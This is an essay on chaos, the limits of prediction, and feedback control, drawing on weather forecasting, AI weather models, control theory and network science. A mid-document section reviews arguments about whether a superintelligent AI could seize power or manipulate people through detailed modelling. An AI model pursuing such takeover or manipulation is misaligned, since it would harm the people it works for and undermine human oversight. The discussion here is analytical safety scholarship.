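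Heninger also says that quantum mechanics makes it impossible in principle to position the ball more precisely than an atom's width. That limit seems too strict for something so heavy. If an 80-gram ball takes a twentieth of a second to reach the first disk, the uncertainty principle allows a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than an atom. But this barely changes his conclusion, because the extra precision makes only ten more bounces predictable. And since the ball and the disks consist of constantly moving atoms, even atomic precision is a generous assumption.

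### Why weather forecasts may have a fixed limit

In the pinball game, each tenfold improvement in measurement lets us predict the same number of extra bounces, however precise the measurement already is. The atmosphere may be harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1969) argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that, for a fluid with swirls of many sizes, shrinking the initial error eventually stops letting us predict any further ahead.

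Lorenz's reasoning rests on the fact that small swirls change faster than large ones. An error in the smallest swirls soon spoils the forecast of swirls twice as wide, then spreads to swirls twice as wide again. In the kind of turbulence he emphasised, a swirl half as wide turns over in about 63% of the time. Suppose an error takes two days to spread to a storm from swirls half its width. The step before that took about 1.3 days, the one before that 0.8, and so on. The infinite series adds up to only 5.4 days, so measuring ever smaller swirls extends the forecast by less each time and never beyond that total. The series actually stops at swirls a few millimetres wide, where friction smooths the air, but nobody will ever measure the whole atmosphere at that scale.

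This argument depends on how the wind's energy is divided among swirls of different sizes. If small swirls have much less energy than large ones, they turn over no faster, each halving adds the same amount of time to the forecast, and there is no fixed limit to prediction. The atmosphere behaves roughly like that at scales above about 400 km and like Lorenz's turbulence at smaller scales. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the main objection to his model, that its equations are for a two-dimensional fluid although his best-known results assume the energy pattern of ordinary turbulence. In simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that many forecasts fail because of large-scale errors rather than errors in the smallest swirls.

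Lorenz (1975) acknowledged that the theory alone does not determine how many days ahead the weather can be predicted. The familiar two-week limit comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, according to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026). It was extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

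Selz and Craig made a more recent estimate in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They ran ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, from sets of nearly identical starting states. They shrank the differences between these states from the size of today's measurement errors to a thousandth of that. Down to about a tenth of today's errors, each reduction lengthened the forecast as the horizon formula predicts. Below a tenth, the remaining errors grew faster, further reductions helped less, and the forecast never lasted longer than 12 or 13 days. That limit depends on the chosen threshold. Selz and Craig treated a forecast as over when the runs had drifted a quarter of the way to complete disagreement. Other physics-based studies put the limit for the middle latitudes at 15 to 17 days.

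Forecasters have not reached any of these limits. Pangu-Weather, an AI model from 2023 that slightly outperformed the leading physics-based model, makes useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns up to a little over nine days ahead. The comparison is rough because the studies measure usefulness differently, but several days of improvement seem possible. Reducing today's starting errors tenfold would achieve most of that improvement.

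### AI forecasts without the butterfly effect

Pangu-Weather and its successors learn from about 40 years of reconstructed weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, rather than solving the equations of motion. This makes them tens of thousands of times faster than physics-based models but affects how they handle small errors.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) gave an AI model tiny initial errors and found that these grew far too slowly. If the model were right, weather would be predictable indefinitely. In 2026 Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models, and none reproduced the growth of small errors realistically. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no rapid growth. GraphCast and GenCast did, but numerical noise caused it, not storms. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed rapid growth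 on graphics processors but not on ordinary ones. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models designed to produce a range of possible outcomes. Errors in these models spread to larger scales about as they should, but the models still reproduced the fast early growth at small scales poorly. Both 2026 studies started from the same day in June 2021, though each covered the whole globe.

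In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing error growth to coarse-graining in the training data. They trained identical networks on records of varying completeness from Lorenz's toy model of the atmosphere, which has 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The network trained on the complete record reproduced something like the butterfly effect. The network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, did not, but its forecasts of those variables had about a seventh as much error. It had learned the average influence of the fast variables without reproducing the rapid growth of their errors.

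Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that advances one hour at a time, small errors grow much faster, and forecasts are useful for only two days. Part of that drop may occur because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which adds some error. Still, the experiments suggest that a forecaster who wants only the large-scale picture can do better by ignoring detail.

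### The 33-day hindcasts

Vonich and Hakim claim to have predicted the weather far more than two weeks ahead. They ran GraphCast from a recorded past state of the atmosphere and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each starting value contributed to the error. They adjusted the starting values slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times while extending the period they were fitting.

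They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, fitting 14 days each time. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted 32 days. These runs stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days, and their resemblance to the real weather remained statistically significant for 33. The adjustments were no larger than typical measurement errors. The fit cannot be simple memorisation, because the adjustable values numbered less than 2% of the values they had to match.

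The method needs the following month's weather to choose the starting state, so it cannot be used for forecasting. Similarly, someone who has filmed 20 bounces of a pinball can work out its starting position far more exactly than any camera could have measured it, but only after the bounces have happened. The 27.5 days of useful skill all fall within the 32 days to which Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state. In the runs fitted to 14 days, errors grew at the normal rate after day 14 and the advantage disappeared at around 30 days, much as it would in an ordinary two-week forecast started on day 14.

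On average, the adjustments strengthened the tropical circulation, which is probably too weak in the recorded data. This average correction can be applied without knowing what will happen in the month ahead, but adding it to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 or 2%.

Vonich and Hakim say that nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time. They claim that the states exist, and that the large-scale atmosphere is therefore probably predictable for at least a month. But small errors don't grow realistically in GraphCast, so a starting state that works in GraphCast might not work in the real atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so much of the adjustment was probably compensating for GraphCast's faults. They suggest a test in a physics-based model that does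 show the butterfly effect, which would be more informative.

### What remains predictable

Beyond the horizon, a forecaster can often still predict statistics. In the fish pond, almost any starting stock leads to the same long-run pattern, in which the pond is less than a tenth full in about one week in five. A fishery could plan around that proportion even though nobody can predict which weeks those will be. Climate predictions are also statistical. We can be confident that next July in Madrid will be hotter than next January, but we can't forecast the temperature on a particular afternoon in either month.

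Heninger and Johnson describe two situations in which even the statistics become unpredictable. The chaos may be *non-stationary*, meaning the long-run pattern itself changes unpredictably, or *multistable*, meaning the system can settle into any of several patterns depending on how it starts. Some regularities can survive even then, such as how a turbulent fluid divides its energy among swirls of different sizes. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that a superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed.

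### Is the brain chaotic?

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of chaos in people, which is best for single cells. Nautilus' *Your brain is on the brink of chaos* describes experiments on the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre thick enough to work on easily. The axon rests at some surrounding sodium levels and fires regularly at others. At levels in between, it fires in unpredictable bursts. In small networks of guinea-pig neurons, researchers found that uncertainty doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

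Chaos also appears in sense organs. When a light flashes slowly, the retina of a salamander or a person responds to each flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, the responses alternate between two forms. Above 12, the pattern repeats only every four flashes, and above 15 it is chaotic.

The evidence for chaos in whole brains is much weaker. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings from the scalp show chaos in normal activity or only noise. The recordings are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If uncertainty grew that fast in ordinary thought, it would increase at least a millionfold in ten seconds, but nobody has shown that it does.

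Predictability also depends on whether the chaos is continuous from atoms up to behaviour. In a computer, the random motion of electrons makes no difference, because the circuits force every bit to be clearly 0 or 1. If some level of the brain averages out microscopic noise in a similar way, the noise never reaches behaviour. AI Impacts finds both chaotic and orderly activity at every level, and suspects that in some important parts of the brain no level averages out the noise. It concludes from this that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain.

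AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories about superintelligence. In one, an AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, which sets off a chain of events that ends with the AI in power. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless because some step would depend on something unpredictable. The page also argues that an AI could not perfect its persuasion by testing messages on an exact simulation of you, because the simulation would stop matching you within about a second.

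The argument about tone of voice is convincing, but the one about persuasion is weaker, because a persuader rarely needs to know your exact train of thought. What people do over months is often easier to predict than what their neurons do over seconds. If a friend has promised to come to your wedding in June, you can be fairly sure she will be there, even though you cannot know whether it will rain. Unlike the weather, she will keep correcting for whatever gets in her way. The paper acknowledges that much behaviour is predictable, and suggests that rules of thumb about people, like climate averages, may outperform detailed models beyond the first second. That would rule out manipulating people through detailed modelling, but it would not show that other methods are weak.

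### Does the argument prove too much?

A common reply to the argument that chaos would limit a superintelligence is that the same argument would rule out human achievement. If plans require prediction and much of the world is chaotic, then people can't plan very far either, yet they have landed on the moon. To conclude that a superintelligence could do little more than people can, one must also assume that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and chaos theory gives no reason to think so.

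Heninger anticipates the objection that expert pinball players are much better than beginners. He answers that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for ramps that return it safely. But then we can't infer from the 12-bounce limit how good a player can get, because controlling a chaotic system is a different problem from forecasting it, and sometimes an easier one. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his essay, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, points out that he draws a conclusion about skill from an idealised table on which nobody is playing.

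*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) uses chaos to argue that superintelligent machines may be little or no more capable than people. In its example, measuring the starting point of a simple chaotic process a million times more accurately extends the forecast from 49 seconds to 74. But predicting slightly further ahead can be a large advantage in competition. The paper itself estimates that a chess player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games, and it notes that a trader who sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market.

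Heninger and Johnson's own conclusions are more modest. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in an essay that intelligence helps less with long-range goals, and that people with narrow AI tools could therefore compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and because intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

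Failure to predict something is also poor evidence that chaos is the reason. The slow churning of the Earth's mantle, which drives earthquakes, may be chaotic, but errors in forecasting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably. Seismologists cannot predict earthquakes mainly because they cannot see what is happening inside a fault, and better instruments might change that. Weather is unusual because scientists have estimated both how far ahead they can forecast it and how far ahead anyone could. Nobody has a comparable estimate for elections, markets or wars, so we cannot tell how close human forecasters are to the limit.

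## Can a system be steered without long-range prediction?

An agent that cannot forecast a system far ahead may still be able to steer it by using feedback. If its corrections are strong enough, each forecast only has to hold until the next correction takes effect, because the next measurement will show what went wrong. An agent that fixes all its actions in advance needs a forecast that holds until the last one.

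Some controllers hardly forecast at all. The governor on James Watt's steam engine was a pair of balls that the engine spun around. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and moved a valve that lowered the steam pressure, which slowed the engine. The only model of the engine built into the governor was that less steam means less speed.

Balancing a stick on your palm is harder, because a stick that starts to fall keeps falling. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) gives the equation for a stick of length *L* with its weight at the top, which implies that a small lean grows by a factor of *e* every √(*L*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-metre stick, that is about a third of a second, so an error grows about 40-trillion-fold in ten seconds. Someone who planned ten seconds of hand movements and then shut their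 eyes would need to know the stick's starting position to within roughly the width of a proton. People who watch the stick and keep moving their hand can balance it for minutes.

A person balancing a stick is limited by the delay between seeing and moving, which is about a fifth of a second. In that time the lean of a one-metre stick grows 1.9-fold, and that of a 15-centimetre pencil grows about fivefold. Any lean caused by a tremor of the hand grows by the same factor before the person can correct it, which is why hardly anyone can balance a pencil.

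### How much does a controller have to measure?

Engineers have worked out the least information that feedback can run on. Suppose that *x* is a system's distance from its target, and that it changes at each step by the rule

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*).

Here *u* is the controller's push and *a* is the factor by which a deviation grows if nobody intervenes. The system is unstable when *a* is above 1 or below −1. The *data-rate theorem* states that a controller can keep an unstable system near its target only if it receives, on average, more than log₂|*a*| bits of measurement per step. Girish Nair and Robin Evans proved a general version in 2004, as did Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter.

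For *a* = 5, roughly the pencil's growth factor, the minimum is about 2.32 bits per step. Suppose *x* could lie anywhere in an interval one centimetre wide. A step later, that interval is five centimetres wide. A push can move the interval but cannot narrow it, so only measurement can reduce the uncertainty. A two-bit measurement identifies which quarter of the interval contains *x*, leaving 1.25 centimetres, which is still wider than the original interval. A three-bit measurement leaves 0.625 centimetres. If the controller receives two bits, then two, then three, in a repeating cycle, the uncertainty changes by a factor of 5/4 × 5/4 × 5/8 = 125/128 every three steps. It therefore shrinks very slowly, using an average of 2.33 bits per step.

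Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, studied a controller that receives one message per step from a fixed list while random noise disturbs the system. They proved that the shortest list that can stabilize the system has one more message than the whole-number part of *a*, the factor by which the system's state grows each step without control. For *a* = 5, that is six messages, or about 2.58 bits per step.

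If *a* is below 2, the controller only needs to measure which side of the target the system is on. Suppose *a* is 1.5, disturbances are at most one unit per step, and *x* is within four units of the target. If *x* is positive, then 1.5*x* is between 0 and 6, and a push of −3 brings it to between −3 and 3. After the disturbance, the system is still within four units of the target, so the controller can repeat this forever.

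Forecasting the same system takes much more precision than controlling it. With *a* = 5, predicting 100 steps ahead from a single measurement requires a measurement accurate to about one part in 10⁷⁰, while the controller only ever has to tell six cases apart. Uncertainty in Heninger's pinball game grows by about the same factor at each bounce, so his 12-bounce limit on prediction would not stop a player who could see and nudge the ball between bounces from steering it.

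In a system with many variables, the controller needs the sum of the bits required for each independent direction in which deviations grow, according to the version of the theorem in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). Directions in which deviations die out by themselves add nothing to this total. This is encouraging for steering a cell or an economy, since both recover from many disturbances without help, but nobody knows how many unstable directions an economy has.

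The theorem also allows pushes of any size. If the largest possible push is *U*, a system with *a* = 5 can't be brought back once it is more than *U*/4 from its target, because each step then adds more to the deviation than the push can remove. The simple formula is for linear systems. It carries over to holding a nonlinear system near a point of balance, but not necessarily to bringing it back from any starting point.

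### What von Neumann said about control

The physicist Freeman Dyson summarized the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that control can work where prediction fails: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) prints this famous remark as von Neumann's own, from about 1950. According to Today in Science History's *Freeman Dyson Quotes*, it is Dyson's description of the idea, from his book *Infinite in All Directions*, in which he recalled a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton. Dyson worded the idea differently when he retold the story in 2009.

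In his own published writing, von Neumann gave prediction a larger part and treated it as something that control requires. His 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* suggested changing local climates by spreading thin layers of coloured matter on ice to melt it. He thought the main difficulty would be predicting in detail what such interventions would do. He expected science to solve this soon, and weather control to arrive within a few decades.

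In 1990, three researchers at the University of Maryland showed that a series of small pushes guided by measurements can bring a chaotic system into a stable motion. Dyson had argued in lectures in 1985, which Dubé and Després quote, that von Neumann was wrong about unstable weather because a small push to a chaotic system only leads to another chaotic motion, which is true when there is a single push.

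### Holding a chaotic system on an unstable cycle

The method in *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating cycles. The system never settles into any of them because they are all unstable, so the slightest deviation grows. But as it wanders, it eventually comes close to each one. To keep the system on a chosen cycle, the controller waits until it passes nearby, then slightly adjusts one of the system's settings so that the next step lands on the cycle or on a path that leads into it. The controller repeats the adjustment whenever the system starts to drift off.

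Dubé and Després use the fish pond rule from earlier sections with a growth factor of 3.8 instead of 4, so a stock of *x* one week becomes 3.8*x*(1 − *x*) the next. The system is still chaotic. If the stock were exactly at one particular level, about 0.7368 of capacity, it would stay there. But near that level, any deviation changes sign and grows 1.8-fold each week, so a deviation of 0.0001 becomes about 0.036 in ten weeks.

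Now suppose the manager finds the stock 0.0001 too high and can slightly alter the growth factor, perhaps by changing how much food the fish get. The formula for the correction is

change in growth factor = 9.28 × deviation.

Raising the factor from 3.8 to 3.8009 for one week, a change of less than 0.03%, brings the stock back almost exactly to 0.7368. Dubé and Després simulated this kind of control with changes of at most 0.1%. They held the system on cycles of one, two, four, five and seven steps in turn, for 2,000 steps each.

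The method does not require equations for the system. Ott and colleagues show how to find the cycles, and how small adjustments affect them, from a record of one measured quantity. Another group soon used the method on a real object, a thin magnetic ribbon that buckled chaotically, and switched it at will between two cycles.

A controller that uses only weak pushes may have to wait a long time before it can act. The manager in the example can act only when the stock is within a few ten-thousandths of the target, and the pond may take thousands of weeks to come that close by chance. Ott and colleagues found that halving the largest allowed push at least doubles the average wait. Random noise can also knock the system off its cycle, after which it wanders chaotically until it happens to come back.

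The controller is also limited to cycles that the system already has. The manager can hold the pond at 74% of capacity with tiny adjustments, but holding it at 50% would require a large change in the growth factor, to 2. Within that limit, chaos helps the controller, because small adjustments can move a chaotic system between quite different cycles, while adjustments of the same size only slightly change the cycle of a system that has settled into a stable one.

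### Steering simulated weather

Chaos control has led some meteorologists to ask whether small, well-chosen pushes could prevent dangerous weather. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested the idea on Lorenz's three-variable model of convection. The model's state circles one of two centres and switches between them at irregular intervals. When plotted, its path looks like the two wings of a butterfly, and Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep the state on one wing.

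One run of the model stood in for nature. The controller received only noisy observations of this run, once every eight time steps, and used them to make three slightly different forecasts. If any forecast showed a switch to the other wing, the controller compared one that switched with one that did not, and used the difference to choose a series of pushes to apply before the next observation. Pushes in random directions did not work.

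With pushes of 0.05 units, less than 4% of the typical observation error, 39 of 40 runs stayed on one wing for more than 100 circuits, compared with only 2 of 40 at 0.02 units. At 0.5 units only 21 runs succeeded, partly because false alarms then triggered large pushes. The comparison with observation error understates the effect of the 0.05-unit pushes, because the controller could push at seven of every eight steps and each push was about 9% of the distance the state moved in one step.

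These weak pushes also needed long forecasts. The results above used forecasts four circuits long, almost 40 times the gap between observations. When the forecasts covered less than about two and a half circuits, control nearly always failed, probably because a switch takes more than two circuits to develop. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) shows that, in the same model, a controller with shorter forecasts can still succeed, but it has to push harder. Forecasters can predict real weather days ahead, but nobody can push the atmosphere very hard.

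Later experiments use larger models. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (2023), Sun, Miyoshi and Richard prevented extreme values in a model that represents the weather at points around a circle of latitude, even though the controller had only partial and imperfect observations. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), Sawada, Minamide and colleagues were the first to try this kind of control on a realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, their controller made 100 one-hour forecasts and used them to choose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea. They aimed to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

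Sawada and colleagues tried six versions, which differed in how large an area the controller could treat. The storm weakened in every version except the most restricted. The best places to act were about 250 kilometres from the centre, and the area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometres. In an earlier study of weakening cyclones by cooling the ocean, the estimated area was about 100,000 square kilometres.

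Even so, the intervention is enormous. The controller removed about half a gram of water from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that comes to roughly 300,000 tonnes of water each time, and the area to treat kept moving. The simulated controller also had far more information than a real one would. It received measurements of wind, humidity and temperature every ten kilometres throughout the storm, and its model was exact because the same model generated the storm. Sawada and colleagues tested only one storm, did not estimate a success rate, and say they have not shown that real cyclones can be controlled.

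Experiments on real storms have achieved much less. In 1961, American researchers flew into Hurricane Esther and seeded its clouds with silver iodide. They continued such attempts until 1981 as Project Stormfury, but never showed that seeding weakens hurricanes. Japan now has a research programme that aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses AI weather models to search for suitable interventions, because physics-based models are too slow for large numbers of trials. This may be risky, since a plan based on small pushes depends on how small disturbances grow, and most AI models that Selz and Craig and others have tested do not reproduce that growth.

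### Can the controller reach the state it wants?

Control theorists call a system *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Rudolf Kalman found that a linear system can be tested by tracing what the input changes directly, what those changes affect next, and so on, until no new effects appear. If these effects cover every independent direction in which the state can vary, the system is controllable. A stick balanced on a hand passes the test because the hand changes the stick's speed, and its speed changes its position.

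A system can pass Kalman's test for controllability and still be impossible to control in practice. Two sticks of equal length balanced on the same hand fail the test, because every movement of the hand affects both sticks identically. If one leans a centimetre further than the other, no movement can correct the difference. If one stick is 1% longer, the pair passes. But to stop a one-centimetre difference from growing, the hand would have to be about a metre to one side of the sticks' tops, and both would fall.

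The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby described a more general limit, the *law of requisite variety*, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a controller faces 100 disturbances and has ten possible responses. If each response leads to a different outcome for every disturbance, the controller cannot reduce the number of outcomes below ten. With the same condition, the number of outcomes is always at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. A central bank with one interest rate, for example, cannot choose a separate inflation rate for each region of a country.

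Ashby's limit restricts coarse control much less than detailed control, because many different outcomes satisfy a coarse goal. Someone who wants a room between 19 and 21 degrees can accept any temperature in that range, so a heater with an on-off switch may be enough.

### Steering a network through a few nodes

In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási published a way to calculate how many nodes of a network a controller has to drive directly to control the whole network. They applied it to maps of real networks, such as which genes regulate which others. Several social networks required very few of these driver nodes, which suggested that a few individuals could in principle control the whole group. In gene networks, the controller would have to drive about 80% of the nodes.

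Both results met objections. Franz-Josef Müller and Andreas Schuppert replied that biologists had already turned skin cells into stem cells with a handful of genes. The two claims are compatible, because the 80% figure applies to moving a cell into *any* combination of gene activities, whereas the biologists only wanted one that cells naturally settle into. Once a few inputs have pushed a cell close enough to such a state, its own dynamics carry it there.

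In 2012 Noah Cowan, Carl Bergstrom and colleagues objected that the calculation ignored how each node behaves by itself. In most real networks a node's activity decays when nothing sustains it. They showed that when this decay is included, a single control signal sent to the right set of nodes is enough for almost any network to pass the test. Because the test is so easy to pass, they argued, passing it does not show that a real network is easy to control. They thought it more useful to ask whether a network is *almost* uncontrollable, like the two sticks of slightly different length. In 2013 Jie Sun and Adilson Motter found that when a network has too few inputs, attempts to compute the control signal often fail even though the network passes the test. They also found that the route between two nearby states can be very long.

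The 2011 calculation uses only the map of who influences whom and treats influence as linear. It leaves out how large the pushes would have to be and whether the people concerned would cooperate, so it does not show that anyone could steer a society through a few well-placed people. Liu and Barabási say that predicting how a network behaves requires an accurate map, the rules of interaction, and the values of quantities such as reaction rates. They say that having all three at once is still infeasible for most complex systems. At the time, maps of protein interactions in human cells covered less than a fifth of the potential interactions. Liu and Barabási add that many control problems do not require all the details.

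### Avoiding the unpredictable part, or replacing it

An agent can also stay away from situations it cannot predict, as professional pinball players do when they catch the ball on a flipper. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) turns this idea into a method. The controller looks for a *safe set*, a collection of states from which a small push can always return the system to the collection, whatever the noise, rather than holding the system on a chosen path. The system still moves chaotically within the set but never enters the region to be avoided. In a version of Lorenz's three-variable model with disturbances of up to 0.080 units, pushes of at most 0.055 were enough. The pushes can be smaller than the disturbances because the controller only has to move the system to the nearest of many safe states, not cancel the noise completely.

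An agent that avoids an unpredictable region gives up whatever it could have gained there. An investor who stays out of volatile markets, for example, misses the profits they sometimes bring.

The other route is to replace the system with a more predictable one. Ott and colleagues mention large and possibly costly alterations as the alternative to their own method, and people often make such alterations. A grower who builds a heated greenhouse no longer needs to know next month's temperature. Biologists who want a cell they can model use the minimal cell JCVI-syn3A instead of a natural one. Sometimes the new system does not need feedback. An upside-down rigid pendulum normally falls over, but it stays upright without any measurement if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. For a ten-centimetre pendulum and a shake of one centimetre either way, about 22 shakes per second are enough.

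Replacing a system can go wrong when the parts removed were useful. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how German foresters replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species, which were far easier to count and manage. The first generation of trees grew well, partly because the old forest had built up the soil, but later generations did much worse. Rebuilding a system also requires a great deal of power over it, so replacement is easier in a laboratory or a factory than in a country whose people can object.

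### What steering depends on

A feedback controller needs actuators, speed, a usable model and sensors, though more of one can partly make up for less of another. Actuators are the things it uses to act on the system, such as a valve, a drug or a tax. The main obstacle to weather control is a lack of actuators, since even a well-aimed intervention requires removing hundreds of thousands of tonnes of water.

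A controller has to correct deviations as fast as they grow. Without control, the hot gas in a fusion reactor would hit the wall within milliseconds, but engineers hold it in place by adjusting magnets thousands of times a second. Economic policy is much slower. Official growth figures come out weeks after the quarter they describe, and a change in interest rates can take more than a year to have its full effect on inflation. A central bank therefore has to forecast that far ahead, however often it meets.

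The model can be crude, as it was in Watt's engine, but it must correctly predict the direction of an action's effect. A thermostat wired backwards will heat a hot room. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) extends the data-rate theorem to controllers that know a system's growth factor only approximately. An error in this factor does more harm the further the system is from its target, because it is multiplied by the deviation. The model only has to be accurate near the system's present state and until the next correction. Frigg and colleagues' slightly wrong fish-pond rule ruined only forecasts that looked several weeks ahead, so a manager who counted the fish every week could still use it.

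The variables a controller needs to measure are not always the ones it acts on. In Lorenz's model, Miyoshi and Sun kept the system on one wing in all 40 runs by observing only the variable *x* and using pushes of 0.05 units. Observing only *z* did not work, because *z* behaves the same way on both wings, so even a perfect record of it would not show which wing the system was on. Yet pushing *z* alone controlled the system effectively.

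## What must be measured, and what can existing data reveal?

To steer a system, a controller has to know something about its present state, which the laws of physics do not supply. Someone has to examine a particular tumour to learn its mutations, or a particular bank to learn how much cash it holds. Even a small fact can be impossible to derive from those laws. If someone picks a password by tossing a coin 128 times, an agent that never saw the coin cannot work out the password by reasoning from physics.

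But an agent doesn't need to measure everything separately. The parts of a system affect one another, so measuring some of them can provide information about others.

### Recovering hidden variables

A system is *observable* if someone who knows its rules can work out all its variables by recording the measured ones for a while. Yadav's *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design* uses the standard example of a system with two variables, position and velocity. Someone who records a train's position can work out its velocity from how fast the position changes. Recording only the velocity isn't enough to work out the position, because a train one kilometre from the station and a train ten kilometres away can have the same velocity the whole time.

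The effects of hidden variables can also be impossible to separate. Liu and Barabási give an example in which the measured quantity depends only on the product of two hidden variables. Suppose a cell makes a chemical at a rate equal to the number of enzyme molecules times the speed of each. Twice as many enzymes working half as fast would make the same amount, so no record of the output alone can be used to determine either the number or the speed.

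Liu and Barabási also describe a way to find the fewest variables someone has to measure, using only a map of which variables appear in which equations. In their example of 11 chemicals in four reactions, measuring three well-chosen chemicals should be enough to work out the other eight. Any chemical that the reactions produce but never use up must be measured, because its amount doesn't affect any of the others. *Observability of Complex Systems* reports the same pattern in a model of cell signalling with 100 variables. In each of 100 random selections of 50 variables to measure, some starting values could not be recovered, and these always belonged to variables that influenced no others.

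Usually, though, a few measurements provide much of the information. *Learning perturbation-inducible cell states from observability analysis of transcriptome dynamics* ranks genes by how much each one reveals about the rest of a cell responding to the insecticide malathion. *Dynamic Sensor Selection for Biomarker Discovery* finds that each additional sensor in a 13-variable cell model reveals less than the one before.

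These results assume that the observer has the right equations. For a living cell, the equations include reaction rates, and Liu and Barabási warn that rates measured in test tubes may not apply inside the cell. Measurement noise is another problem. If two readings of a train's position are taken a hundredth of a second apart, and each is wrong by up to a millimetre, the velocity calculated from them can be wrong by up to 20 centimetres per second. A system can therefore be observable in theory even when noise makes estimates of its hidden variables too inaccurate to use.

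### What instruments miss in cells and societies

Single-cell RNA sequencing shows which genes are active in a cell by counting its RNA messages. The usual method misses many of the messages. It also breaks the cell open, so biologists get one snapshot and can't see what that cell would have done next. They try to reconstruct how cells change over time by sequencing thousands of them and arranging them in a plausible order, but in 2018 Caleb Weinreb, Allon Klein and colleagues showed that quite different processes can produce the same snapshots. For example, if half the cells in a dish are in one state and half in another, they may be switching between the two all the time or not at all.

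Better instruments can remove some of these limits. Fluorescent labels let biologists follow a few proteins in a living cell, and in 2022 Wanze Chen, Bart Deplancke and colleagues published Live-seq, a method that draws a tiny sample of fluid from a cell, usually without killing the cell. A superintelligence might invent much better methods, but it would still have to build and use the instruments.

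Many readings are also indirect. Functional brain scanners detect changes in blood oxygen, which peak about five seconds after the neurons fire, and each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Medical records partly reflect what doctors think. In a 2018 study of records from two Boston hospitals, Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber found that for 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Staff who order a blood test at three in the morning, for example, are usually worried about the patient. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves a limit on how far analysing such records can separate patients' physiology from the hospital's way of working.

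In societies, the people who have the information may withhold it or lie about it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among individuals, such as a shopkeeper who knows which customers pay late. The drinking that people report in surveys typically adds up to only about half of the alcohol sold. The political scientist Timur Kuran argued that the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents, because so many people had hidden their opposition.

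An AI that could read private messages would overcome some of this difficulty, but it would still miss anything people had not written down. Some preferences hardly exist until a person has to choose.

### Seeing and doing

Even complete and accurate records are usually not enough to predict what would happen if somebody intervened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses pricing as an example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). A shop cannot work out from sales data alone what would happen if it doubled a price. For instance, if the shop has raised prices only in busy weeks, high prices will go with high sales in its records.

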